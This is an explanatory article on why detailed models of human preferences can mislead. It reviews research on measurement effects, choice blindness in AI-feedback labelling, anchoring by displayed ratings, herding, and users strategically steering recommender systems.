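# Why complex models of human preferences can fail: performative reactions and noise in feedback data

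## What does a preference model learn from?

A preference model is a rule for predicting what people like or will choose, based on their past responses. These responses, or feedback, can be ratings, purchases, clicks or survey answers. Video services use preference models to fill a home page, market researchers use them to estimate demand for a product, and AI developers use them to train language models on human judgements. In each field, someone has to decide how much detail about an individual the model should contain. More detail allows a closer fit to that person, but it also makes it easier for the model to fit parts of the feedback that don't reflect the person's preferences.

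When Netflix still asked for star ratings, a subscriber might give a documentary five stars, knowing that Netflix kept the rating. The next evening she might give a silly comedy three stars, then watch another one the evening after. Variety reported from a Netflix press briefing in March 2017 that members generally rated documentaries above silly films but watched the silly films more often. Netflix had collected over 10 billion star ratings by then, but Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, said the company had come to give them less weight than "the implicit signal of your behavior". Variety gave no figures for the size of the gap, and a person can watch many comedies while liking each one a little less than a good documentary.

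Her five stars probably mix several things. Part of the rating reflects how much she liked the film. Part may come from knowing that the rating goes on record, since five stars for a serious documentary are also a way to present oneself as a serious viewer. The rest is accident, such as a good mood or a careless click. A simple sum keeps these apart:

**feedback = preference + distortion + noise**, or y = θ + b + ε

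The preference θ is the response she would give on average if nobody measured, watched or predicted it. The distortion b is the part of her reaction to measurement that recurs whenever she gives feedback of this kind. The noise ε varies between occasions and averages to zero over many of them.

Suppose she would give documentaries 3 stars and comedies 4 if her ratings weren't recorded. Recording them consistently raises her documentary ratings by 1.5 stars and lowers her comedy ratings by 0.5. On those evenings, random noise also raises the documentary's rating by 0.5 and lowers the comedy's by 0.5, so the documentary gets 3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5 stars and the comedy gets 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 3. If she goes on to rate a hundred films of each kind, the noise nearly cancels out and her averages settle near 4.5 and 3.5. A model of her ratings would then have plenty of data but still rank documentaries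 above comedies, the reverse of her preferences.

Let τ² be the variance of true preferences between people, β² the variance of the distortion between people, m the average distortion, and σ² the variance of the noise in one response. Averaging many responses from one person reduces only the noise. Averaging over many people also cancels the distortions that differ from person to person, but it keeps m, the inflation that everybody shares, and erases the real differences in taste that τ² measures.

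*ManzaiSet* (2025), a dataset of viewers' responses to Japanese manzai comedy, shows how ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the item. Its 228 participants watched performances in random order, and their ratings rose by an average of 0.488 points with each position, from a mean of 77.95 for the first performance to 83.15 for the tenth. Familiarity, mood or a shifting sense of the scale could explain the rise. It is modest compared with the spread of the ratings, which had a standard deviation between 17 and 20 points at both the first and tenth positions. In one viewer's data, the extra points go to whichever acts she happened to see late, so a model of her taste would overestimate how much she likes those acts. Across all the viewers, each act comes late about equally often, so the ranking of the acts hardly changes.

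### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's actions. The stars are stated preferences, and the evenings with comedies are revealed ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) lists problems with both. People do not always report honestly, and the wording of a question can influence their answers. Their actions can also be misleading evidence, because people choose with limited time and knowledge. The paper notes that Armstrong and Mindermann showed formally in 2018 that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour alone, unless the observer adds normative assumptions. Similarly, observations of y can determine the sum θ + b, but not θ and b separately, however many there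 are. Separating them requires something from outside the feedback, such as a choice that nobody recorded or an assumption about which responses to trust.

Measuring either kind of feedback can change it. According to *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix's announcement that it was dropping star ratings, many members misunderstood the stars because ratings on shopping and review sites go into an average that other customers see. A member who believes this may rate with those customers in mind. The company argued that people recognise thumbs up and down as a way to teach the system about their own tastes. Ratings activity rose by 200 per cent in tests, though some of the rise may be because two buttons are less work than five stars. Viewing can change too. Netflix's help page lists the time of day, the device and how long a member watched among the inputs to its recommendations, and a member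 who knows this can stop a film early to influence her future recommendations.

Both kinds of feedback are still in use. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment on Netflix, measures how well a title suited a user by whether they watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day and whether they gave it a thumbs up. The thumbs ratings come only from plays long enough to trigger the prompt, so they leave out people who stopped watching almost at once.

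It is less clear than Netflix's decision suggests which of the two is closer to the true preference. Quartz reported that some subscribers thought the stars were for rating how good a film objectively was, while Netflix wanted to know how much they had enjoyed it. Their ratings would then be sincere but measure quality instead of enjoyment. This would harm a model of enjoyment as much as performative ratings do, because the error is systematic and collecting more ratings doesn't average it out.

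The stars and the comedies could also both be sincere. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Customers listed films in advance and could keep three at home for as long as they liked. Volunteers scored a sample of films for long-term benefit ("should") and short-term pleasure ("want"), and the researchers extended these scores statistically to the whole catalogue. Over four months in 2006, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 discs. The same customer kept a film about 2 per cent longer for each standard deviation it leaned towards "should". When two films went out one after the other, customers returned them in reverse order 13.3 per cent of the time if the first film leaned more towards "should", and 11.3 per cent if the second did.

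Milkman and colleagues attribute this to present bias, a tendency to favour immediate pleasure when a choice takes effect at once. Customers had little reason to list films for show, since they would receive the films they listed. However, the effect is small, and documentaries are a weak example of it. With other attributes equal, customers kept documentaries only about 1 per cent longer, a difference that was not statistically significant, compared with about 5 per cent for foreign films. Of the 3,915 customers with enough rentals to check individually, at roughly 26 films each, just 55 per cent showed the expected tendency.

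Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a formal model of such a divided person. An impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a far-sighted self decides whether to stay only when the current one does not. Longer sessions would mean happier users if people had no impulsive self, but because they do, a platform can lengthen sessions and leave the user worse off by choosing items that keep the far-sighted self from deciding. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will not refill it. They treat the far-sighted self's wishes as the user's actual preferences, and on that view the comedies may be the misleading part of the record. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how often this happens on a real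 service.

So we have to define θ before we can estimate it. A service that wants to predict what its members will watch tonight has a different target from one that wants its members to be glad, in a year, that they subscribed. The same five-star rating can be close to the truth for one purpose and badly distorted for the other.

### Two senses of "performative"

In everyday speech, performative behaviour is staged for an audience. A viewer who awards five stars to look cultured, to others or to herself, is performative in this sense. In machine learning, the word has a technical meaning that applies to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses it for the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. If a service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction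 come true. A forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers, which makes the forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this influence as a distribution shift, in which the environment produces different data once the model is in use.

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast can exist. If the outcome is a continuous function R(ŷ) of the prediction ŷ, and both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of R must meet the diagonal where outcome equals prediction. A forecast at that point comes true even after it is published.

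This kind of accuracy can have little to do with preference. Let ŷ be the predicted share of evenings on which the viewer picks a documentary. Without promotion she would pick one on 10 per cent of evenings, but the service promotes what it predicts, so the actual share is R(ŷ) = 0.1 + 0.5ŷ. A model based on her ratings might start at 0.9, and she then watches documentaries on 55 per cent of evenings. A model refitted to that behaviour predicts 0.55, and the actual share falls to 0.375. With further refitting, the prediction settles at 0.2, where it is exactly right but twice the share she would have chosen without promotion.

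Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model at such a resting point performatively stable, because the data that appear after its deployment give no reason to change it. They restate a theorem that Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020, which shows that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function, which measures the model's error, is sufficiently well behaved. They also distinguish learning, in which a platform reduces its error by finding out what people do under present conditions, from steering, in which it moves people towards behaviour it can predict with less error. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence the data, but adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

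*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that performative prediction occurs whenever a prediction concerns people. Grunberg and Modigliani had already distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no causal power. For example, a forecast of someone's taste has no effect if nobody sees or uses it.

Staging and steering can reinforce each other. The viewer's flattering five-star ratings lead the service to promote documentaries. She watches a few because of the promotion, and her viewing record then appears to confirm the ratings. A "performative reaction" is any change in feedback caused by measurement, observation or prediction, whether or not the person intends it.

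### Individual models and aggregate methods

An individual model has separate parameters for each person. The simplest example is a personal average, which predicts the viewer's star rating for her next documentary as the mean of her ratings for earlier ones. An aggregate method makes the same prediction for everyone, or everyone in a large group. Its simplest form is the average rating over all viewers or, for a choice between two options, a majority vote.

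A restaurant's star rating on a review app is an aggregate, and every visitor sees the same number. Netflix replaced its stars with a personal percentage match, which it described as a prediction based on the individual's own viewing habits and behaviour, not a measure of popularity. In practice the two approaches overlap, and Netflix's recommendations also draw on members with similar tastes, according to its help page. This method is called collaborative filtering, and Franklin and colleagues explain that it assumes people with similar behaviour or backgrounds have similar preferences.

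In the film scores that Milkman and colleagues collected, only about 21 per cent of the variation in single raters' scores reflected differences between films. The rest was disagreement about the same film. Averaging the scores of eight or nine raters raised the estimated reliability to 0.70. But some of the disagreement presumably reflected real differences in taste, since a war documentary can feel like a duty to one viewer and a treat to another. Averaging discards these differences along with the noise, whereas a model of each individual keeps both.

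### The Bradley-Terry model

Much feedback consists of choices between two options. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Each option has a score s, and the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

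If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88 per cent chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If the viewer picks a comedy over a documentary on 73 evenings out of 100, the comedy's score is about 1 higher. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score a language model's outputs based on human comparisons.

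The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a fixed score, regardless of when the choice is made or who is present, and treats any variation in choices as chance. If comedies score 1 point above thrillers and thrillers 1 point above documentaries, the model predicts that a viewer will choose comedies over documentaries 88 per cent of the time, which can be tested. A viewer whose taste depends on the evening or on who is in the room may not fit that prediction.

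Distortion in a person's choices carries over into the fitted scores, and the quality of the fit doesn't show it. Suppose the comedy's true score is 1 above the documentary's, but having her choice on record adds 2 to the documentary's score. She will then choose the documentary 73 per cent of the time. The fitted model reproduces her choices exactly, and more comparisons under the same conditions only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. Noise moves the scores closer together, because the model measures them against the randomness of the choices, so a person who answers erratically looks as if she hardly cared.

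A preference model can learn from everyone's comparisons together (an aggregate method) or from one person's comparisons (an individual model). An individual model can represent a taste that few others share, but it learns from far fewer comparisons and picks up all the distortion in them.

The claim to test is that detail about a person helps a model only if it captures the preference rather than the distortion or the noise. The result depends heavily on what the model has to predict. A model that has learned that the viewer inflates her ratings of documentaries will predict her next documentary rating well, because she will inflate that one too, but it will do badly at predicting what she chooses when she isn't thinking about how the choice will be recorded. Success on ratings held back from the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detailed model has found what she likes.

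## Does asking people about their preferences change them?

Market researchers often ask consumers how likely they are to buy a product in the coming months, and use the answers to forecast sales. This method assumes that answering doesn't affect what people buy. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found that people who had answered one question about their intentions later bought at a higher rate, which they named the mere-measurement effect. *When Questions Change Behavior*, by Levav and Fitzsimons, gives the figures for cars. In a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people, a simple question about buying a car raised the purchase rate over the next six months by more than 35 per cent. This increase is relative, and few people buy a car in any six-month period, so it amounts to a small number of extra buyers.

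But people with little intention of buying became even less likely to buy when they answered the question repeatedly. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

Asking people about a whole product category can also change which brand they pick. Levav and Fitzsimons describe an earlier study in which answering such a question made car owners more likely to buy the brand they already owned, and people without a car more likely to buy a brand with a large market share. One explanation is that the question brings existing attitudes to mind, so people act on them more readily.

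Van Kerckhove, Geuens and Vermeir, in *Intention Superiority as a Mechanism of the Mere Measurement Effect*, tested this with students who ranked five unfamiliar candy bars. Some then said how likely they would be to try one of the bars, and others said how positive they felt about the bars being available. Later, all of them named the brand they would like to win in a prize draw. Among the 92 who went straight to this choice, 76.4 per cent of those asked about their intentions named their top-ranked brand, against 56.8 per cent of those asked about their attitudes. The second-ranked brand got 16.4 and 21.6 per cent. In the units of the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the first and second brands was about 1.54 in the intention group and 0.97 in the attitude group. The order of the brands was the same in both groups, but someone fitting a model to the choices would infer that the intention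 group cared more about the difference. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), although a similar gap appeared among the other students, who did a reaction-time task before choosing.

The wording of the question matters too. Levav and Fitzsimons gave 99 undergraduates a survey, presented as market research, and then offered them a choice between rice cakes and chocolate-chip cookies. Of the students whose survey didn't mention fatty food, 92 per cent took the cookies. The share fell to 65 per cent among those who had estimated how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week, and to 38 per cent among those who had estimated how likely they were to avoid it. The percentages are rough because each group had only about 25 students, but someone who recorded only the snack choices would have drawn very different conclusions about what the students liked, depending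 on the group.

### How large is the effect?

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants. They use the broader name question-behaviour effect, which also covers voting, exercise, blood donation and other behaviour besides shopping. The average difference between people who answered a question and people who did not was 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24). If half of the people who were not asked would do something, an effect of this size means that about 59 per cent of those who were asked would do it.

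That average is probably too high. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, as one would expect if researchers tend to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. When Wood and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 18 studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.15, or about 56 per cent in the same example.

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary under the same title, are more sceptical. Wood and colleagues had included studies that did not assign people to groups at random. Rodrigues and colleagues' own review of 33 randomised trials of health behaviour had found an effect of only 0.09. They knew of only one trial with a plan registered in advance, and it showed no effect. Two large trials published afterwards, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, also found none. But those two trials focused on questions about anticipated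 regret, and studies with such questions had an average effect of only 0.08 in Wood and colleagues' data, so the trials are weak evidence against the effect of a plain question about intentions.

Wood and colleagues found a much larger average effect in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and among students (0.31) than among other people (0.12). Asking people to predict their behaviour had an effect of 0.29, while asking about their intentions had an effect of 0.12, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also shrank as more time passed between question and behaviour. In *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues also report that researchers have studied a wide variety of questions and behaviours and proposed many competing explanations.

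Surveying the general public in everyday life should therefore change behaviour a little, but much less than the early car study suggests. Most of these studies measured whether people did something, such as giving blood, rather than which of several options they chose. A question that makes everyone slightly more likely to buy a car will inflate a forecast of total sales more than it changes a ranking of the brands.

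### Constructed preferences

The theory of constructed preferences, associated with the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, holds that people often have no existing preference for a question to alter or strengthen. Instead, they construct one when asked, drawing on the wording, the options on offer and whatever comes to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises the evidence for this theory. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

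The opposing view is that people have stable preferences and researchers measure them badly. The Bradley-Terry model, with its fixed scores, assumes this stability. On this view, talk of deaths frightens people and changes their answers without changing their preferences. In the notation of the previous section, the wording adds a distortion b to an unchanged θ.

If preferences are stable, a researcher can look for the wording that distorts them least, or average over several wordings. If people construct their preferences when asked, no wording is the correct one. It may then make no sense to ask what a viewer would have thought of an unfamiliar documentary if nobody had surveyed her, because she would never have formed an opinion of it.

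Experiments can't easily settle whether asking people about their preferences changes them, because a defender of stable preferences can attribute any inconsistency to measurement error. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that did not exist. Their choices may not reflect preferences made up on the spot, because someone with perfectly stable tastes would also be indifferent between identical stockings and have to break the tie somehow. The experiment mainly shows that people can be wrong about why they chose.

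Each view may be right about different choices. Kanwal and Tran, who favour the constructed view, note that making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Morwitz and colleagues found that questions about a product had less effect on people who had experience with it. A viewer who has seen two hundred comedies presumably knows roughly how much she likes them, but may have no settled opinion on Hungarian documentaries. This is a problem for recommender systems because recommendations are most useful for things people don't know yet, and those are the things for which the assumption of a stable preference is least secure.

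### Choice blindness

People can also fail to notice when a choice they have just made is switched. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu's account, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave confident, detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, so moral convictions seem harder to swap unnoticed than preferences between strangers' faces.

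Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparison that AI developers use to train language models. Fifty people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, each read 20 prompts with two AI responses and picked the better response. On half of the trials, the next page showed a single response, usually the one they had picked, and asked them to justify their choice in writing. On four trials per person, that page showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91 per cent of the swaps went undetected. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

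Wu argues that undetected swaps corrupt the training data, whether participants missed them or noticed and kept quiet, but this does not follow from the experiment. Participants could see both responses when they chose, and the site recorded their choice before swapping anything. An ordinary annotation site would have recorded the same choice. Missing the swap suggests that a participant remembered the choice poorly or had little interest in the page that followed. It does not show that the recorded choice was wrong or that the participant would choose differently on another day. Testing whether choices change would require showing people the same pairs twice, which the paper lists among its future directions.

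The written justifications make the 91 per cent less striking. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5 per cent), participants justified the response they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. They had evidently kept their preference and may not have read the page. Another 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either response. Only 42 (21 per cent) clearly drew on the swapped text, which full choice blindness would require.

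Inattention probably explains much of this. The participants were doing paid piecework on unfamiliar texts and had little to gain from reporting what looked like a fault in the website. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was the wrong one. Yet 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models initially coded the justifications, which is easy when the complaint is explicit but harder when a vague sentence could refer to either text.

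The sample is also small. Wu gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 86.2 to 94.2 per cent, which treats the 200 trials as independent. But each person contributed four trials, and all 18 objections came from 11 people. Treating each person as the unit increases the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to between 5 and 6, depending on how the objections were spread among those 11. The main finding still holds for this group, but we can't infer from it how trained annotators would do on a site that keeps both responses in view.

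Wu's participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. The dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63 per cent of the time. If half of the participants' choices were random and the other half matched the labels at the researchers' rate, agreement would be 56.5 per cent, so many of the choices may have been careless. Alternatively, the participants may have read carefully and had different tastes, or many of the pairs may have been too close to call. Wu also tested AI judges and trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

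Choice blindness may matter more for its effect on later choices. Wu cites follow-up studies in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer it later, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Telling people what they like can apparently influence their later preferences, and a recommender system tells them what they like whenever it displays a predicted rating.

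### Ratings on display

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments, many of them by the same researchers, in which participants saw a predicted rating, watched or listened to the item, and then rated it themselves. In some experiments the researchers invented the prediction, and in others they took it from a real recommender system and moved it up or down. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the participant's own rating by about 0.35 stars on average, for films, television shows, songs and jokes alike.

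Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number people have just seen. In the classic experiments, people guess facts they don't know, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries, and the anchor fills a gap in their knowledge. That explanation is less convincing when people rate a joke they have just heard. Adomavicius and colleagues consider several others, including that people trust the system and treat its prediction as information about what they ought to like.

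The effect also appears when money is at stake. In another experiment, participants had to sample songs and could then buy them at a price they named. One extra star in the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20 per cent. The prediction may have made the songs more enjoyable, or it may have led people to think the songs were worth more. The experiments don't show whether people's preferences changed or only what they reported.

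Average ratings from other customers can also act as anchors. *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes a laboratory study that compared these averages with personalised predictions ("we think you'd rate this 4.5"). Each biased participants' later ratings by a similar amount. Showing both together did not increase the bias, and participants who saw both gave more weight to the personalised prediction.

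The two displays affect a preference model differently, though. An average pulls all viewers of a film towards the same number, and collecting ratings from more viewers does not remove that pull, so it becomes part of m, the distortion that people share. A personalised prediction pulls each viewer towards the number predicted for her. If the system's errors differ from viewer to viewer, averaging over many people cancels some of the resulting distortion, but a model of one viewer keeps all of it.

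### Herding

The effect can build up when many people follow a visible rating one after another. In *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, Tang and Ho (2019) cite an experiment by Lev Muchnik and colleagues in which adding one artificial upvote to a forum post right after publication made further upvotes more likely. Tang and Ho ask whether a platform can still learn how good an item is when earlier votes influence later ones.

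Whether the platform can learn an item's true quality depends on how users herd. Let θ now stand for the share of users who have a good experience with the item, and ρ for the share of positive ratings so far. Suppose first that the chance of another positive rating is a fixed mixture of the two, say 0.7θ + 0.3ρ. Over time, ρ settles where ρ = 0.7θ + 0.3ρ, which is only true if ρ = θ. The platform therefore still learns the true quality with enough ratings, though herding slows it down.

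Tang and Ho's other model assumes that people trust a rating more when more ratings stand behind it. After n ratings, the chance of a positive one is

(wθ + nρ) / (w + n)

where w is the weight that users give to their own experience. As n grows, the crowd's past opinion counts for more and more, and the accidents of the first few ratings never wash out. If 60 per cent of users have a good experience and w is 10, the average rating of such an item ends up between 45 and 75 per cent in about two thirds of cases and outside that range in the rest. Two equally good items can therefore finish far apart, and no number of further ratings will reveal that they are equal. Tang and Ho prove that no method of choosing which items to show can reliably overcome this, as long as everybody sees the history. In a stylised version of the problem, hiding the history from a small portion of users was enough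 to make learning possible again.

When people judge independently, combining their ratings cancels out their errors. Seeing an existing rating makes their judgments less independent, so the errors cancel less well, and the average alone doesn't show this.

### How a system comes to train on its own influence

A recommender system uses people's ratings to refit its model and to check the accuracy of its predictions. Both uses become less reliable if the predictions have influenced the ratings. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars but the service displays a prediction of 4. If her rating moves 35 per cent of the way towards the display, she gives 3.35. The service then measures an error of 0.65 stars instead of the true error of 1, and the squared error is 42 per cent of its true value.

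If anchoring of this strength were the only distortion, the system's error would shrink with each new rating. Suppose the service refits on the new rating and displays 3.35 for a similar film that the viewer would also give 3 stars. She then rates it about 3.12, and after a few more rounds the prediction is close to 3. If the service averages all her ratings instead of using the latest, the error shrinks more slowly, and about 0.09 stars remain after ten films. This calculation assumes that anchoring is equally strong in every round. Adomavicius and colleagues note that most studies have measured only the immediate effect, and that researchers know little about how long it lasts.

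A system's influence over what people watch is harder to avoid. Viewers mostly rate films they have seen, and they mostly see what the service shows them, so the data contain many ratings of films the model predicted they would like and few of the others. If the service predicts 2 stars for a film that a viewer would give 4, it is unlikely to recommend the film, so it probably won't get the rating that would correct its prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues found no detectable bias in later ratings when a list of recommendations left out the predicted scores. A service can therefore avoid the anchoring by hiding its predicted scores, but its recommendations still affect which films get rated.

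## When do people shape their feedback on purpose?

People sometimes knowingly misstate their preferences. They may want to look good to whoever reads the answer, show loyalty to a group, or influence what a system offers them next. Any of these motives could lead someone to give a thumbs down to a song she enjoys, but each distorts the data differently.

### Looking good

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that other people will approve of. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a political form of it, which he called preference falsification. People misrepresent what they want because they feel social pressure. Since people judge public opinion by what others say, they can keep praising a government that most of them privately dislike. Kuran used this to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost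 everyone.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, measured the gap between private and public choices. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked people in strongly Republican states to authorise a one-dollar donation to an anti-immigration organisation. 54 per cent agreed when promised complete anonymity, but only 34 per cent did when told that someone from the research team might contact them to check their answers. Among participants who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, 47 per cent agreed when promised anonymity and 46 per cent when told they might be contacted. People apparently hid their support only when they thought it was unpopular where they lived.

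This bias pushes most people in the same direction, so it is part of the shared distortion m. It can also change quickly. A pollster who asked the public version of the question before and after the news about Trump would have seen support rise by about 12 points, although private support had not risen.

### Expressing loyalty

In political surveys, people sometimes give an answer to support their side, whether or not they believe it. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the 2009 and 2017 presidential inaugurations and asked which contained more people. The 2009 crowd was plainly larger, but 15 per cent of Trump voters picked the 2017 photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters. It's hard to explain this as a sincere mistake, because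 the answer was on the screen. Most Trump voters did not pick the wrong photograph, however, so most did not use the question to show support for him.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid people for correct answers to questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. Someone who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by choosing the one that flatters her party, so paying for "don't know" gave her a reason to admit it.

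Researchers disagree about how much of the partisan gap is insincere. Paying for correct answers rewards people for guessing what the researchers consider correct. A respondent who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still give the official figure to get the money, so the fall in the gap may overstate how much people were pretending. But some people may give up a few cents to support their party, which would make the estimate too low. Berinsky (2018) found little expressive responding on political rumours, such as the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*. The insincere share probably depends on the question, so the 80 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to every partisan disagreement.

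Party loyalty pushes Republicans' and Democrats' answers in opposite directions. In a sample with equal numbers from each party, some of the distortion cancels in the overall average, but it remains in an average for either party alone.

### Steering a music player

People can also change their feedback to influence what a system shows them later, which is called strategization. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive users, who respond to each item in the way they enjoy most at the time, from strategic users, who consider all the recommendations still to come. Strategic users' behaviour should depend on how they think the algorithm works and whether they expect it to recommend anything to them.

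To test this, Cen and colleagues built their own music player. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding participants with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so the groups did not differ in the music they heard.

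Half of the participants read that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, one group learned that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song. A control group got no such information.

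The information made a large difference to how often people used the like and dislike buttons. Those who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, while those who had read about listening time rated 6.4, with the control group roughly in the middle. Average listening time did not differ detectably between these groups. People who had read about listening time varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were staying longer with songs they wanted more of, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

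Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour. On average, people who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked controls such as pause and rewind 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song, and that time varied less. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from. The researchers report that counting likes and skips per song leads to the same interpretation. This check matters because people who skip more hear more songs in five minutes and so have more chances to press a button.

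### Were participants just doing what the researchers wanted?

Participants in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to see and do it, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who reads that an algorithm uses likes may press the like button to be helpful. Cen and colleagues argue from the pattern of results that this cannot be the main explanation, though they did not run a separate test for it.

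The study's best evidence comes from the participants who expected recommendations. Each participant saw only one of two descriptions of the study's purpose, and neither mentioned which actions mattered. No instruction referred to the pause and rewind controls, but participants who expected recommendations still clicked them more. The effect on likes and dislikes was also larger among people who used music services more than once a week (4.7 extra, compared with 1.5 for the others). These frequent users presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

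The evidence from telling participants about the algorithm is weaker. Cen and colleagues point out that people who read about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions did not mention these buttons. But a cooperative participant could easily infer that the buttons mattered less. When discussing demand effects, the researchers also call the change in the variation of listening time significant, which contradicts their own results.

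People who expected no recommendations also seem to have responded to the information about as much as people who expected them. If participants were trying to steer their recommendations, the information should have mattered more to those with something to gain. Cen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that participants brought habits from real music services. That is plausible, but people who wanted to help the study would have behaved the same way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people change their feedback when they expect something from it more strongly than the claim that they tailor it to a particular algorithm.

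### Steering in daily life

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the free-text answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent as definite strategization, 28 per cent as none and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the results seem to have varied widely between sessions. The question also gave examples of strategization, which may have prompted people to remember doing it.

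In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found a similar share, with around 60 per cent saying they did something to influence their feed. Some deliberately watched what they wanted more of, and others used likes and follows. Asked what they would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing, ten said they would watch things they currently avoid, such as embarrassing videos, and nine said they would watch things they liked but did not want filling up their feed. These two groups look the same to the platform because both skip videos they would enjoy, although the first is probably worried about its image and the second is trying to control what its feed shows.

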